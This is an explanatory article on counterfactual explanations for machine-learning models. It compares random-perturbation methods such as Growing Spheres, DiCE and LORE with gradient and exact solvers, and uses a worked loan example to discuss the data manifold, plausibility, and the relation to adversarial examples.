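# Random perturbation and generative sampling in counterfactual explanations, and how each can leave the data

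## Counterfactual explanations and the data manifold

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. In the standard example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. A counterfactual gives the applicant something usable without describing any of the millions of interacting variables that a modern model may contain. The input whose prediction needs explaining is called the factual, x, and the altered input is the counterfactual, x′.

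Researchers find x′ in two main ways. Minimal-change methods search the input space for the smallest edit that flips the prediction. Some follow the model's gradient, some use exact solvers, and random-perturbation methods draw candidates at random around the factual and keep the nearest one that flips the prediction. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues designed an early random-perturbation method, Growing Spheres, for users who have no data beyond the input being explained (*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2017). Generative methods use a model trained to produce realistic data to generate an example of the wanted class that resembles the factual. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes much the same distinction between methods that perturb the original until the prediction changes and methods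 that use generative models for realism.

Both routes can mislead, as Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) illustrate with a single image in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple neural network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then looked for changes that would make it classify a particular 9 as a 7. The minimal-change method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, which the network classified as a 7 with high probability. This image tells a viewer little about what a 7 looks like. A method built on a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images into a few coordinates and rebuilds them, returned something much more like a real 7. But the autoencoder is separate from the network being explained, so the shape of that 7 may owe more to the autoencoder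 than to the network. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful to the degree that it is consistent with what the explained model has learned about the data.

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) compares methods that explain image classifiers by replacing some of an image's pixels and recording how the prediction changes. It reports that crude replacement values produced images unlike the training data, which led the explanations to mark unimportant pixels as important. Replacement values from a generative model reduced this problem, but when the model could predict important pixels well, the replacement changed little and the explanation missed them.

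### The search as an optimisation problem

The minimal-change idea has a compact mathematical form. Let f be the model, y′ the wanted output and d a distance between inputs. The task is to

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′.

Wachter and colleagues replaced the hard constraint with a penalty, which standard optimisers can handle:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

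The first term is zero when the model's output equals the target y′ and grows with the square of the difference between them. The second grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. When λ is small, the best solution stays near x and barely changes the prediction, so the procedure solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. This search can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternative explanations, since the nearest counterfactual is not always the most helpful one.

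The counterfactuals depend heavily on the distance function d. In one of the paper's experiments, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and the search looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With ordinary squared Euclidean distance, correct solutions to this problem gave race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1, values such as 0.9 and −0.4. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 made the correct solutions change the grade-point average instead, from 3.7 to −1.6 for one student and from 2.7 to 8.4 for another.

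Wachter and colleagues got better answers with a different distance. They summed the absolute changes (the L1 or Manhattan distance), dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. With race still held to 0 or 1, the grade-point averages no longer changed, and the student with the 2.7 average needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. The absurd grades were gone, but the objective still had no term for realism and does not guarantee equally sensible values on other data.

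### Four properties and the data manifold

Researchers usually judge a counterfactual by four properties. One is validity, which is whether x′ receives the wanted prediction or, over a set of cases, the share of counterfactuals that do. This is a modest requirement. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish a weak form, in which the change alters the decision for this one input with everything else held fixed, from a strong form, in which no input containing the new values gets the old decision. Their toy classifier picks an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, changing the activity from climbing to skiing changes the outing from the cinema to the mountain. This change is valid only in the weak sense, because on a mild day the classifier still picks the cinema for a friend who prefers skiing.

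Proximity measures how close x′ is to x. It is usually scored as the distance between them under a stated metric, so a lower score is better. Sparsity measures how few features differ between the two. It is usually scored as the number or fraction of changed features, so a lower score is again better. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out a possible trade-off between the number of features changed and the total amount of change, since a tiny adjustment to every feature may keep x′ close to x but be hard to understand. In their example, Alice's mortgage application has failed. An extra $10,000 or $50,000 of income would secure the loan, but she would rather hear about the smaller sum, and would rather change one thing than several.

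Plausibility is how well x′ fits the distribution of real data, usually the data of the wanted class. Formally, Altmeyer and colleagues call x′ plausible if it behaves like a draw from the true distribution of inputs in the target class. Higher plausibility is better, but many published scores measure implausibility, so lower scores are better. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the word differently, to mean that a counterfactual is legitimate and leaves immutable features such as race unchanged. Verma and colleagues treat that requirement under actionability. This is separate from fit to the data, since an input can be realistic but still out of reach for the person who receives it.

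Plausibility is based on the idea of a data manifold, the thin region that real inputs occupy in the space of possible inputs. For example, almost no grid of random pixels forms a digit, and in a table of people, age tends to rise with years of work and with each new degree. A point away from this region is off-manifold. Verma and colleagues show that a valid counterfactual can be off-manifold with a drawing of one refused applicant and two paths across the decision boundary. Both paths end at valid counterfactuals, but the shorter one ends outside the manifold, while the slightly longer one follows the manifold to its endpoint.

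Proximity and plausibility conflict to some extent because requiring x′ to lie on the manifold removes candidates from the search. The nearest plausible counterfactual can therefore never be nearer than the nearest counterfactual of any kind, and how much farther away it lies depends on the model and the data. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, a benchmark of 14 methods, observe that validity and proximity alone often lead to unrealistic explanations. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) calls the trade-off between proximity and plausibility the least resolved part of the field. Most methods handle it with a weighted sum of penalties. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) instead multiplies four scores, one for each property, so a zero on any of them makes the product zero.

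Wachter and colleagues recognized this difficulty early from research on adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes to an image that make a classifier assign it to another class. They noted that, with a suitable distance measure, finding such a perturbation is the same task as finding a counterfactual. Because the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones, they concluded that having x′ come from a "possible world" matters at least as much as keeping it close to x.

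### A loan model with two applicants

A small invented case makes the geometry concrete. A lender records two features of each applicant, income and savings, both in rescaled units. People who earn more have also saved more, so the records lie close to the line savings = income, between 0 and 1.5, with a spread of 0.1 across the line. That narrow band is the data manifold. The model approves a loan when

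3 × income − savings − 2 ≥ 0.

The minus sign on savings looks like a mistake because, of two people with equal incomes, the one with less in the bank scores higher. Training may not remove it, since income and savings move together in the data. For an applicant on the line, with both features equal to t, the score is 3t − t − 2 = 2t − 2, and approval begins at t = 1. A more sensible rule, income + savings − 2 ≥ 0, also gives 2t − 2. Off the line, the two scores differ by 2 × (income − savings). One spread away from the line, the difference is about 0.28, while scores along the band run from −2 to 1. The rules therefore disagree mostly about applicants near the cut-off, and a little noise in the training labels could hide even that disagreement. Altmeyer and colleagues make a related point about deep neural networks, which have so many parameters that the data do not determine what the network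 learns.

Applicant A has an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.5, in the middle of the band. The model gives A a score of −1 and refuses the loan. Applicant B has the same income but savings of −0.2, which is lower than any in the records, perhaps because of an overdraft or a typing error. This puts B about five spreads from the line. The model refuses B as well, but B's score of −0.3 is closer to approval than A's, despite B's lower savings.

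### Three meanings of "anomalous"

B is an anomalous input, meaning a factual that is itself unlike the training data. Such inputs, also called out-of-distribution, vary in how far they are from that data. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, imagine a classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is further from the training data than a blue hexagon, because its colour is new as well as its shape.

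In an anomalous explanation, by contrast, the problem is x′. The law student with a grade-point average of 3.7 was an ordinary case, but the explanation gave an anomalous counterfactual average of −1.6. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines a counterfactual as plausible if its feature values do not make it an outlier. Applicant A could receive an anomalous explanation even though nothing about A is unusual.

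A counterfactual can also explain why an anomaly detector flagged an input as anomalous. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) generates such counterfactuals for the local outlier factor, a score that compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The method looks for the smallest change that brings a flagged point back under the detector's threshold. In the paper's example of a temperature sensor on an assembly line, the counterfactual is a reading that would have counted as normal, which helps an engineer judge whether the line is overheating or the sensor has failed.

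These questions have separate answers. Suppose the lender also runs a fraud detector and it flags B. A counterfactual that makes B's record look normal may not get B the loan, since A's record is normal and the model refused it. In medical data, the word "abnormal" can cause further confusion. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) shows an abnormal heart trace and a counterfactual that the classifier labels normal. "Abnormal" is one of that classifier's classes, so a trace can be abnormal and still closely resemble other abnormal traces in the training data.

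### Who uses counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues wrote for people affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. Plausibility matters a great deal for the last purpose, since advice that describes an impossible applicant is useless, but it may matter less for contesting a decision. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual can direct people to the parts of their record worth checking for mistakes. If B's savings figure is a typing error, B would benefit most from learning that.

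An auditor looks for evidence about the model. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, even though the applicant can't change it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

Developers use counterfactuals to find bugs, and even an unrealistic one can be informative. Keshtmand and colleagues mention a self-driving car that mistakes a fire hydrant for a stop sign, where the developer asks what the image would have to look like for the car to recognise the hydrant. Laugel and colleagues state that they aim to understand the classifier rather than the reality it approximates, and they accept that the generated examples may be absurd. A counterfactual that exploited the minus sign on savings would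 help the lender's developers discover it, but would be poor advice for applicant A.

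## How random perturbation finds a counterfactual

Random perturbation needs only the ability to submit inputs to a model and read its decisions. It tries altered versions of the factual until one gets the wanted prediction. Finding a version that stays close to the factual and changes few features is harder, because a yes or no alone does not reveal the location of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the prediction changes.

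### Growing Spheres

Laugel and colleagues define the cost of moving from x to x′ as

c(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖₂ + γ · ‖x − x′‖₀.

The first term is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance. The second counts the features that differ, and γ sets the price of each one. The goal is the cheapest x′ that the model puts in the other class. The count jumps by whole numbers and the user knows nothing about the model, so Laugel and colleagues do not minimise the cost directly. Their algorithm, Growing Spheres, first finds a nearby flipped point, meaning one with the other prediction, and then undoes as many of its changes as it can:

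1. Draw n points in a small ball of radius η around x and query the model on each.
2. If any point is flipped, the boundary may be much closer than η, so halve η and draw again. Repeat until the ball contains no flipped point.
3. Draw n points in a shell outside the ball, then in the next shell out, and so on, until a shell contains a flipped point. Each shell has thickness η.
4. Keep the flipped point nearest to x.
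5. Reset the feature with the smallest change to its original value and query the model again. Continue while the point stays flipped. When a reset undoes the flip, return the last flipped point.

Each draw combines a uniformly random direction with a random distance between the shell's inner and outer radius.

Applicant A from the loan example, with income and savings of 0.5, illustrates both stages. The nearest point on the boundary is an income of 0.8 with savings of 0.4, about 0.32 away. With η = 0.001 and n = 10,000, the settings in the paper's experiments, the search goes through more than 300 shells and makes about three million queries before it returns a point very close to (0.8, 0.4). The greedy pass then tries to reset savings, the smaller of the two changes. With savings back at 0.5, the score falls to −0.1 and the model refuses the loan, so the pass stops with both features changed.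 But raising income alone to 0.84 would also have secured the loan. With γ = 1, the cost function gives 1.34 for that change and 2.32 for the returned point, so Growing Spheres can miss the change that minimizes its own cost function.

Laugel and colleagues tested the algorithm on 39,644 articles from the news website Mashable, each described by 58 numerical features, such as the number of words in its title. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicted whether an article had more than 1,400 shares. Its AUC was a modest 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 11,893 test articles, no explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer. For one article, about the White House's search for programmers, changing only two features would reverse the forest's prediction that it would be unpopular. The least popular article it referenced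 would need 2,016 more shares, and the most-shared articles for its keywords would need 913 more on average.

The greedy pass works well on a forest because the forest's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Many small changes cross no threshold, so the pass can undo them and the prediction stays flipped.

In a second test, a support vector machine separated handwritten 8s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. The explanations changed at most 62 pixels. Many were at the bottom left, where closing a loop turns a 9 into an 8, but others were in the top right corner, where the changes had no obvious meaning. Laugel and colleagues thought a person would probably still read one altered 9 as a noisy 9. They accept absurd examples, so they treated this as a finding about the classifier, which had learned where the two digits differ but not what makes either recognisable.

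The same search can use a stricter test than a flipped prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) uses it to look for counterfactuals that are likely to stay valid after the model changes. In its worked example, the search draws five candidates in a large sphere, finds some that pass and halves the radius. No candidate in the smaller sphere passes, so the search widens the radius until two do, then returns the closer one.

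### The cost of dimension

With two features, 10,000 random directions include one that points almost straight at the boundary, but with hundreds of features, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to it. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance δ from x. A step of length r at an angle θ to the shortest route moves r · cos θ towards the boundary, so it reaches the boundary when r = δ / cos θ.

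In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Among n random directions, the best-aligned one has a cosine of about z/√d, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/n. (*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) derives the limiting distribution of this best alignment.) The first flipped point then lies at a distance of about

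r ≈ δ · √d / z.

For n = 10,000, z is about 3.7. With the 58 features of the news data, √d is 7.6, so the search finds a point about twice as far away as the nearest one. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, √d is 28 and the point is about 7.5 times as far away. Drawing a million directions raises z only to about 4.75, so at 784 dimensions the point is still about 5.9 times as far away. Growing Spheres gets some of the benefit of extra directions because it draws new ones in every shell.

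*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, when the decision boundary curves little, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary before it changes the prediction, where d is the number of input dimensions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the result to other kinds of random noise. Random noise therefore rarely changes a classifier's decisions, even when a much smaller, well-aimed change would. This makes the classifier robust to noise, but it hinders a random search for a counterfactual, which is trying to find that smaller change.

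The first stage of Growing Spheres changes nearly every feature because a random direction almost never has a component of exactly zero. A step of length r changes each feature by about r/√d, whether or not the model relies on that feature. Only a fraction z²/d of the step's squared length goes towards the boundary, which is about 24% with 58 features and less than 2% with 784. The rest is sideways movement, which has no effect on the prediction if the boundary is flat. The greedy pass can remove some of these changes, but the ones that remain keep their randomly drawn sizes.

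### Random search in DiCE

The open-source library DiCE began with *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), which aimed to give people several different counterfactuals to choose from. The library now includes gradient methods for differentiable models and sampling methods for any model, including a random search. *GLANCE* (2024) chose the random search as its source of candidate counterfactuals because some of DiCE's other methods needed gradients, the genetic algorithm was slow, and searching existing data gave changes that were hard to make.

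In the DiCE source code, the random search starts by making copies of the factual, 1,000 by default. In each copy, it picks one feature at random and replaces its value with a random draw from that feature's whole permitted range. It then queries the model and saves the copies that get the desired prediction. The next round repeats these steps on the already changed copies. The search runs for at least two rounds, then stops as soon as it has as many distinct counterfactuals as the user requested. If it has more, it chooses among them at random. When the training data are available, a final step tries to make the results sparser by adjusting the continuous features.

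DiCE's random search is almost the reverse of Growing Spheres, which starts with small changes to every feature and then removes most of them. DiCE changes one or two features at first, but by any amount within their ranges, and its main search doesn't use distance from the factual. The results can therefore be sparse but far away. *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) explains an income prediction for a 41-year-old with a capital gain of 2,174. One answer from DiCE's random search changed only the capital gain, raising it to 19,004. Another raised it to 75,157 and changed one other feature.

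The permitted ranges therefore largely determine how close a counterfactual stays to the original input, which other methods control with a distance function. In DiCE's tutorial *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, which uses the same kind of income data, one counterfactual for a 27-year-old raises the age to 85. When the user limits age to between 22 and 50, the suggested ages are 37, 38 and 47. According to the tutorial, the random search also gives less sparse results than DiCE's main implementation, and the problem grows as the user asks for more counterfactuals. This may be because later counterfactuals come from later rounds, which change more features.

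### LORE's genetic neighbourhood

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, let the candidates evolve instead of drawing each one afresh. Their method, LORE, starts with many copies of the factual. In each of ten generations it selects the best candidates, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces some values with draws from the distribution of that feature in the data. To find flipped points, it gives each candidate z the score

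fitness(z) = [1 if z is flipped] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x],

where the distance d runs from 0 to 1. Every flipped candidate scores at least 1 and every other candidate scores less than 1, so the search favours flipped points first and close ones second. A separate run looks for nearby points that keep the original prediction. The two runs together produce 1,000 points, concentrated around the part of the boundary nearest to the factual.

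LORE then trains a small decision tree to imitate the model on these points and takes the explanation from the tree. In one of the paper's examples, the tree predicts a loan denial for a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. LORE finds the branches that lead to approval and keeps those the applicant comes closest to satisfying. One requires only an income above 900, and another requires only a different job.

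Such a rule covers a range of inputs, so it gives the applicant more information than a single point would. But the rule describes the tree, and a change that flips the tree's decision may not flip the model's. Guidotti and colleagues therefore separately measure whether the tree and the model agree on the counterfactual. Growing Spheres does not have this problem because it checks every point it returns against the model.

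### Fewer queries with ACE

Millions of queries are practical when the model runs on the user's own computer, but too expensive when, for example, a bank uses another company's model and pays for each query. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) presents a method for this situation, which uses the model's previous outputs to decide where to sample next.

ACE uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the classifier's output at untested points and the uncertainty of each estimate. It combines these estimates with a function to minimize that includes distance from the factual, distance from the boundary and sparsity, and it discards candidates that the local outlier factor marks as outliers. For each possible query, it calculates the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which that point would improve on the lowest value so far. Expected improvement can be high because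 the point's predicted value is low or because the estimate there is very uncertain. ACE queries a point with high expected improvement, updates the Gaussian process with the classifier's output, and repeats.

In a two-dimensional demonstration, ACE needed 14 queries and Growing Spheres needed 501. ACE's counterfactual changed one feature and lay 0.68 from the original input. Growing Spheres found a closer counterfactual, 0.59 away, but it changed both features. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, ACE averaged 71 queries over 100 runs on one input, while Growing Spheres averaged about 28,000.

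It is less clear which method finds closer counterfactuals. For that diabetes input, those from Growing Spheres were much closer, at an average distance of 5.5 against 34.1 for ACE. These distances use the features' original units, so features with large values dominate them. When Guerrero and Rojas explained 100 different inputs and divided each feature by its standard deviation, ACE's counterfactuals were closer on average, at 2.5 against 3.2 for Growing Spheres.

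Growing Spheres had more trouble with categorical features, where a small step in a random direction has little meaning. In a dataset of tic-tac-toe boards, each of the nine features is a square that holds a cross, a nought or nothing. Growing Spheres found a counterfactual in 11 of 100 runs for one board and in none for another, where it used about a million queries per run. ACE succeeded every time, with fewer than 70 queries on average.

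### Gradient search and exact solvers

A gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues calculates the direction instead of guessing it. For applicant A, the gradient of the score is (3, −1), which points straight at the boundary. The score must rise by 1 and the gradient has length √10, so a step of length 1/√10 in that direction lands exactly on (0.8, 0.4). If the boundary is flat, one step is also enough with 784 features. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) prove in *DASH* that such a step is exact for a common type of neural network as long as the path stays within a region where the network is linear.

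This speed depends on having a useful gradient. A random forest has none, because its output is constant between thresholds, and a commercial model may return only a decision. Pal and colleagues point out that gradient searches that combine distance and prediction error in one objective may also stop without finding a valid counterfactual. A random search can discard every candidate that doesn't flip the prediction.

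Exact solvers express the model as a set of mathematical constraints, find a counterfactual, and prove that no closer one exists. They need the model's full structure and weights. For neural networks with ReLU units, a standard building block, finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard, so solving time can grow very quickly with network size.

The methods therefore differ in what the user has to know:

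| Method | Access to the model | Knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | Predicted class | The factual, with features on a common scale |
| DiCE's random search | Prediction scores | The range or categories of each feature |
| LORE | Predicted class | The range of each feature and, for mutation, its distribution |
| ACE | Predicted class | Some starting points, or each feature's mean, variance and bounds; data for the outlier check |
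| Wachter-style gradient search | Output and gradient | Each feature's typical variation, if the distance uses it |
| Exact solvers | Full structure and weights | The bounds of each feature |

Growing Spheres has the smallest requirement in the table, but it still needs some information about the data. It assumes that all features share the same scale, and a user who has never seen the data must get that scale from another source. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data* makes this requirement explicit by supplying a list of categories and ranges, such as 1 to 99 for weekly working hours, in place of the data.

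### Near-identical candidates

A random search usually produces many more counterfactuals than anyone wants. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) call this problem prolixity. In their example, a loan applicant could receive a separate counterfactual for every $10 increase in salary. They describe random perturbation as "blind" because it generates candidates without reference to known cases, and they propose adapting real cases instead.

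In applicant A's search, about 1,400 of 10,000 random draws from a shell 0.35 from A would get the loan, even though the shell is only slightly beyond the boundary's nearest point. All of them have incomes between about 0.75 and 0.85, so they amount to much the same advice. Keane and Smyth accept that keeping only the smallest change solves this redundancy, and Growing Spheres does keep only one point, but the redundancy returns when a user wants several options.

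In the DiCE tutorial, a random search for four counterfactuals for the 27-year-old returned four people with an associate degree, aged 87, 67, 61 and 72, and no other changes. One counterfactual from an earlier run with a different random seed had a professional degree and an age of 39.

Mothilal and colleagues addressed this in the original version of DiCE by choosing the whole set of counterfactuals together. Their objective uses a determinantal point process, which gives a higher score to a set whose members differ more from one another. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes the result as a penalty on similarity within the set, balanced against closeness to the factual. DiCE's random search has no such penalty. It removes exact duplicates but treats ages of 67 and 72 as different answers.

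## Why the smallest change often leaves the data

Even a perfect search for the smallest change can return a counterfactual unlike any real case. Training controls a classifier's behaviour only where there are training data. Elsewhere the classifier still makes predictions, and its decision boundary may be much closer to the factual there than it is among real cases. When it is, the smallest change that crosses the boundary leads off the data manifold.

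### The shortest route for applicant A

Applicant A's closest approved point, (0.8, 0.4), is 0.28 from the line savings = income, or 2.8 times the spread. If applicants are normally distributed around the line, only about one in 200 lies that far from it.

Asking for a sparser change doesn't solve the problem. If only income may change, it has to rise to 0.83, which still leaves the applicant 2.4 spreads from the line. Moving closer to the data makes the counterfactual more distant from A:

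| Requirement | Closest approved point (income, savings) | Spreads from the line | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.40) | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Change income only | (0.83, 0.50) | 2.4 | 0.33 |
| Stay within two spreads | (0.86, 0.58) | 2 | 0.37 |
| Stay within one spread | (0.93, 0.79) | 1 | 0.52 |
| Stay on the line | (1.00, 1.00) | 0 | 0.71 |

The slope of the score has two parts, a along the line and b across it. The shortest step that raises the score by m has length m / √(a² + b²) and moves m · b / (a² + b²) away from the line. In the loan model, a is √2, b is 2√2 and m is 1, so the distance from the line is the 0.28 given above.

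The training data determine a quite precisely but leave b uncertain, because applicants vary so little across the line. In the more sensible rule, income + savings − 2 ≥ 0, a is the same and b is zero, and the closest approved point is (1, 1), which is on the line. As b grows from zero, the closest approved point moves away from the line, reaching a maximum of 3.5 spreads away when b equals a. Once b exceeds a, the boundary comes so close to A that the whole step shrinks, although nearly all of it goes across the line.

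Images are an extreme case because hundreds of directions lead off the manifold, and small slopes in the classifier's output along each of them add up to a large total. The smallest change that flips the classification is then one that people barely notice, as with the 9 that a network classified as a 7.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a similar explanation. Training images fill a tiny part of the input space, and images of different classes are far apart, yet the classifier assigns every possible input to one of a few classes. If a small change to an image changes its predicted class, the new input is therefore probably in a region where the classifier had no training data. Freiesleben expects this to be less of a problem for tabular data with a few meaningful features, because models often extrapolate better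 there and a sparse change is less likely to break the relationships between features.

### Justified and unjustified counterfactuals

The problem also occurs in small tables. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) studied datasets of this kind and found many places where a classifier's answer had no support in the training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that the classifier correctly assigns to the same class, without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual has no such path, for example because it lies in an isolated pocket of the wanted class that contains no training examples.

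Their illustration uses two classifiers trained on a two-feature version of the iris flower dataset, both with a test accuracy of 0.78. The random forest has a small square of one class inside another class's region. The support vector machine instead assigns a class to a distant corner that contains no data. Test accuracy does not reveal either fault because the test data lie elsewhere.

Nobody can check every continuous path through a black-box model, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next and all with the same predicted class. Their test for a factual x has four steps:

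1. Find the nearest training example that the classifier correctly assigns to another class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points uniformly in the ball and query the classifier on each.
3. Group the points of the other class with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that here joins points within ε of each other. Points in the same cluster as the training example are justified.
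4. Sample outwards in shells, towards the next-nearest training examples, to see whether the remaining clusters connect to one of them. A cluster that stops growing before it connects is unjustified.

The training example from the first step is itself a justified counterfactual, so any closer one must lie inside the ball.

With a random forest of 200 trees, this ball contained unjustified counterfactuals for 37% of test inputs in an artificial dataset of two half-moons, 41% in the iris data, 63% in the Boston house price data and 81% in the criminal recidivism data. With a support vector machine, the Boston figure was 29%. In the recidivism data, an average of 27% of the counterfactuals sampled around each input were unjustified.

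Laugel and colleagues then tested three search methods on the most vulnerable inputs, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Growing Spheres returned a justified point in 63% of cases on the iris data and 94% on the recidivism data. LORE, modified to return points instead of rules, ranged from 70% to 100%. HCLS, which looks for the most confident prediction within a distance limit, ranged from 63% to 95% and did slightly better than Growing Spheres overall. Laugel and colleagues suggest that this is because HCLS counterfactuals may lie farther from x, which makes them more likely to avoid the pockets.

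This test would not detect applicant A's problem, because justification rules out isolated pockets but doesn't require a counterfactual to be plausible. The loan model has a straight boundary, so everything it approves forms one connected region, and a path within that region links (0.8, 0.4) to real applicants whom the model correctly approves. A's counterfactual is therefore justified, even though it is 2.8 spreads from the data. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which also has a straight boundary, never produces unjustified counterfactuals.

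### Provably closest counterfactuals

Growing Spheres and LORE are approximate methods, so a better search might have avoided some of these failures. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from an exact solver, which avoids this problem.

Their method, CPCF, uses the structure of tree ensembles such as random forests. Each tree compares features with thresholds, and together the thresholds divide every numerical feature into intervals. Two values in the same interval always follow the same branches, so the solver only has to search a finite set of interval combinations. It discards combinations that cannot give the wanted class or cannot improve on the shortest distance found so far.

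To check plausibility, Khouna and colleagues trained an isolation forest, a type of outlier detector, on the examples of the wanted class and set it to reject 10% of them. The detector should accept about 90% of the closest counterfactuals if they are as realistic as those examples. The table gives the results for random forests of 100 trees, and the median time per counterfactual before and after they added plausibility as a constraint.

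| Dataset | Accepted without the constraint | Seconds without the constraint | Seconds with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 96% | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Students Performance | 90% | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| COMPAS (recidivism) | 82% | 2.0 | 17.8 |
| Online News Popularity | 82% | 6.3 | 21.6 |
| Phishing | 80% | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Credit Card | 70% | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| German Credit | 68% | 3.4 | 12.2 |
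| Spambase | 50% | 11.6 | 43.4 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 22% | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 | 18.5 |

The acceptance rate was below 90% on eight of the ten datasets. A second exact solver, OCEAN, gave rates within four percentage points of the first solver's on every dataset. The problem remains when the search has no random error, so it comes from the objective, which rewards only closeness.

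The size of the problem depends heavily on the data. In the Seeds dataset, the seven measurements of wheat grains, such as area and perimeter, are closely related. A small change to one measurement can break its relationship with the others, which may explain why so few of the closest counterfactuals pass.

An imprecise search can make this problem worse. *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) ran DiCE's genetic search for four different counterfactuals per person. Its outlier detector flagged 20% of the results on German credit data, but 83% to 93% on Taiwanese credit-card data and the Adult income data. These counterfactuals also required much larger changes than those from exact methods, without being more realistic.

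### The relation to adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to fool a model, "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) analyses mathematically how close the two are.

Suppose that, near x, the score is linear with weights w, and that it has to rise by m. The shortest step that achieves this is

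m · w / ‖w‖².

A Wachter-style search with squared Euclidean distance approaches this step as the weight on the prediction error increases. DeepFool, a method for attacking classifiers, takes the same step directly, so an attacker who used it on applicant A's record would also reach (0.8, 0.4).

Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the Wachter-style search can also give the same result as another standard attack, Carlini and Wagner's, when both use suitable settings. For other settings, they derive an upper limit on the distance between the two results, and this limit is smaller when x starts near the boundary. They prove a similar equivalence for one pair of methods that search through a generative model.

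Researchers disagree about whether and how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues argued that the altered images in research on adversarial examples do not come from a possible world, and that this research used unsuitable distance functions, which spread tiny changes over many variables.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changed features mean to people. A person can understand that a higher income would have secured a loan, but learns nothing useful from hearing that an image was classified as a building because of the redness of one pixel. Neither sparsity nor being possible in the real world distinguishes the two, because altering a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and some adversarial images still fool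 classifiers after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift suggest that an image classifier's decision could have a useful counterfactual if researchers could identify human concepts inside the network, such as a unit that responds to hubcaps.

Freiesleben disagrees, giving the example of a perfect image classifier. It would have no adversarial examples, because it never makes a mistake, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks similar to a given 3. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Freiesleben adds that a model with meaningful features can still be attacked. For example, a loan applicant who discovers that the model favours pet owners could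 claim to have two more pets.

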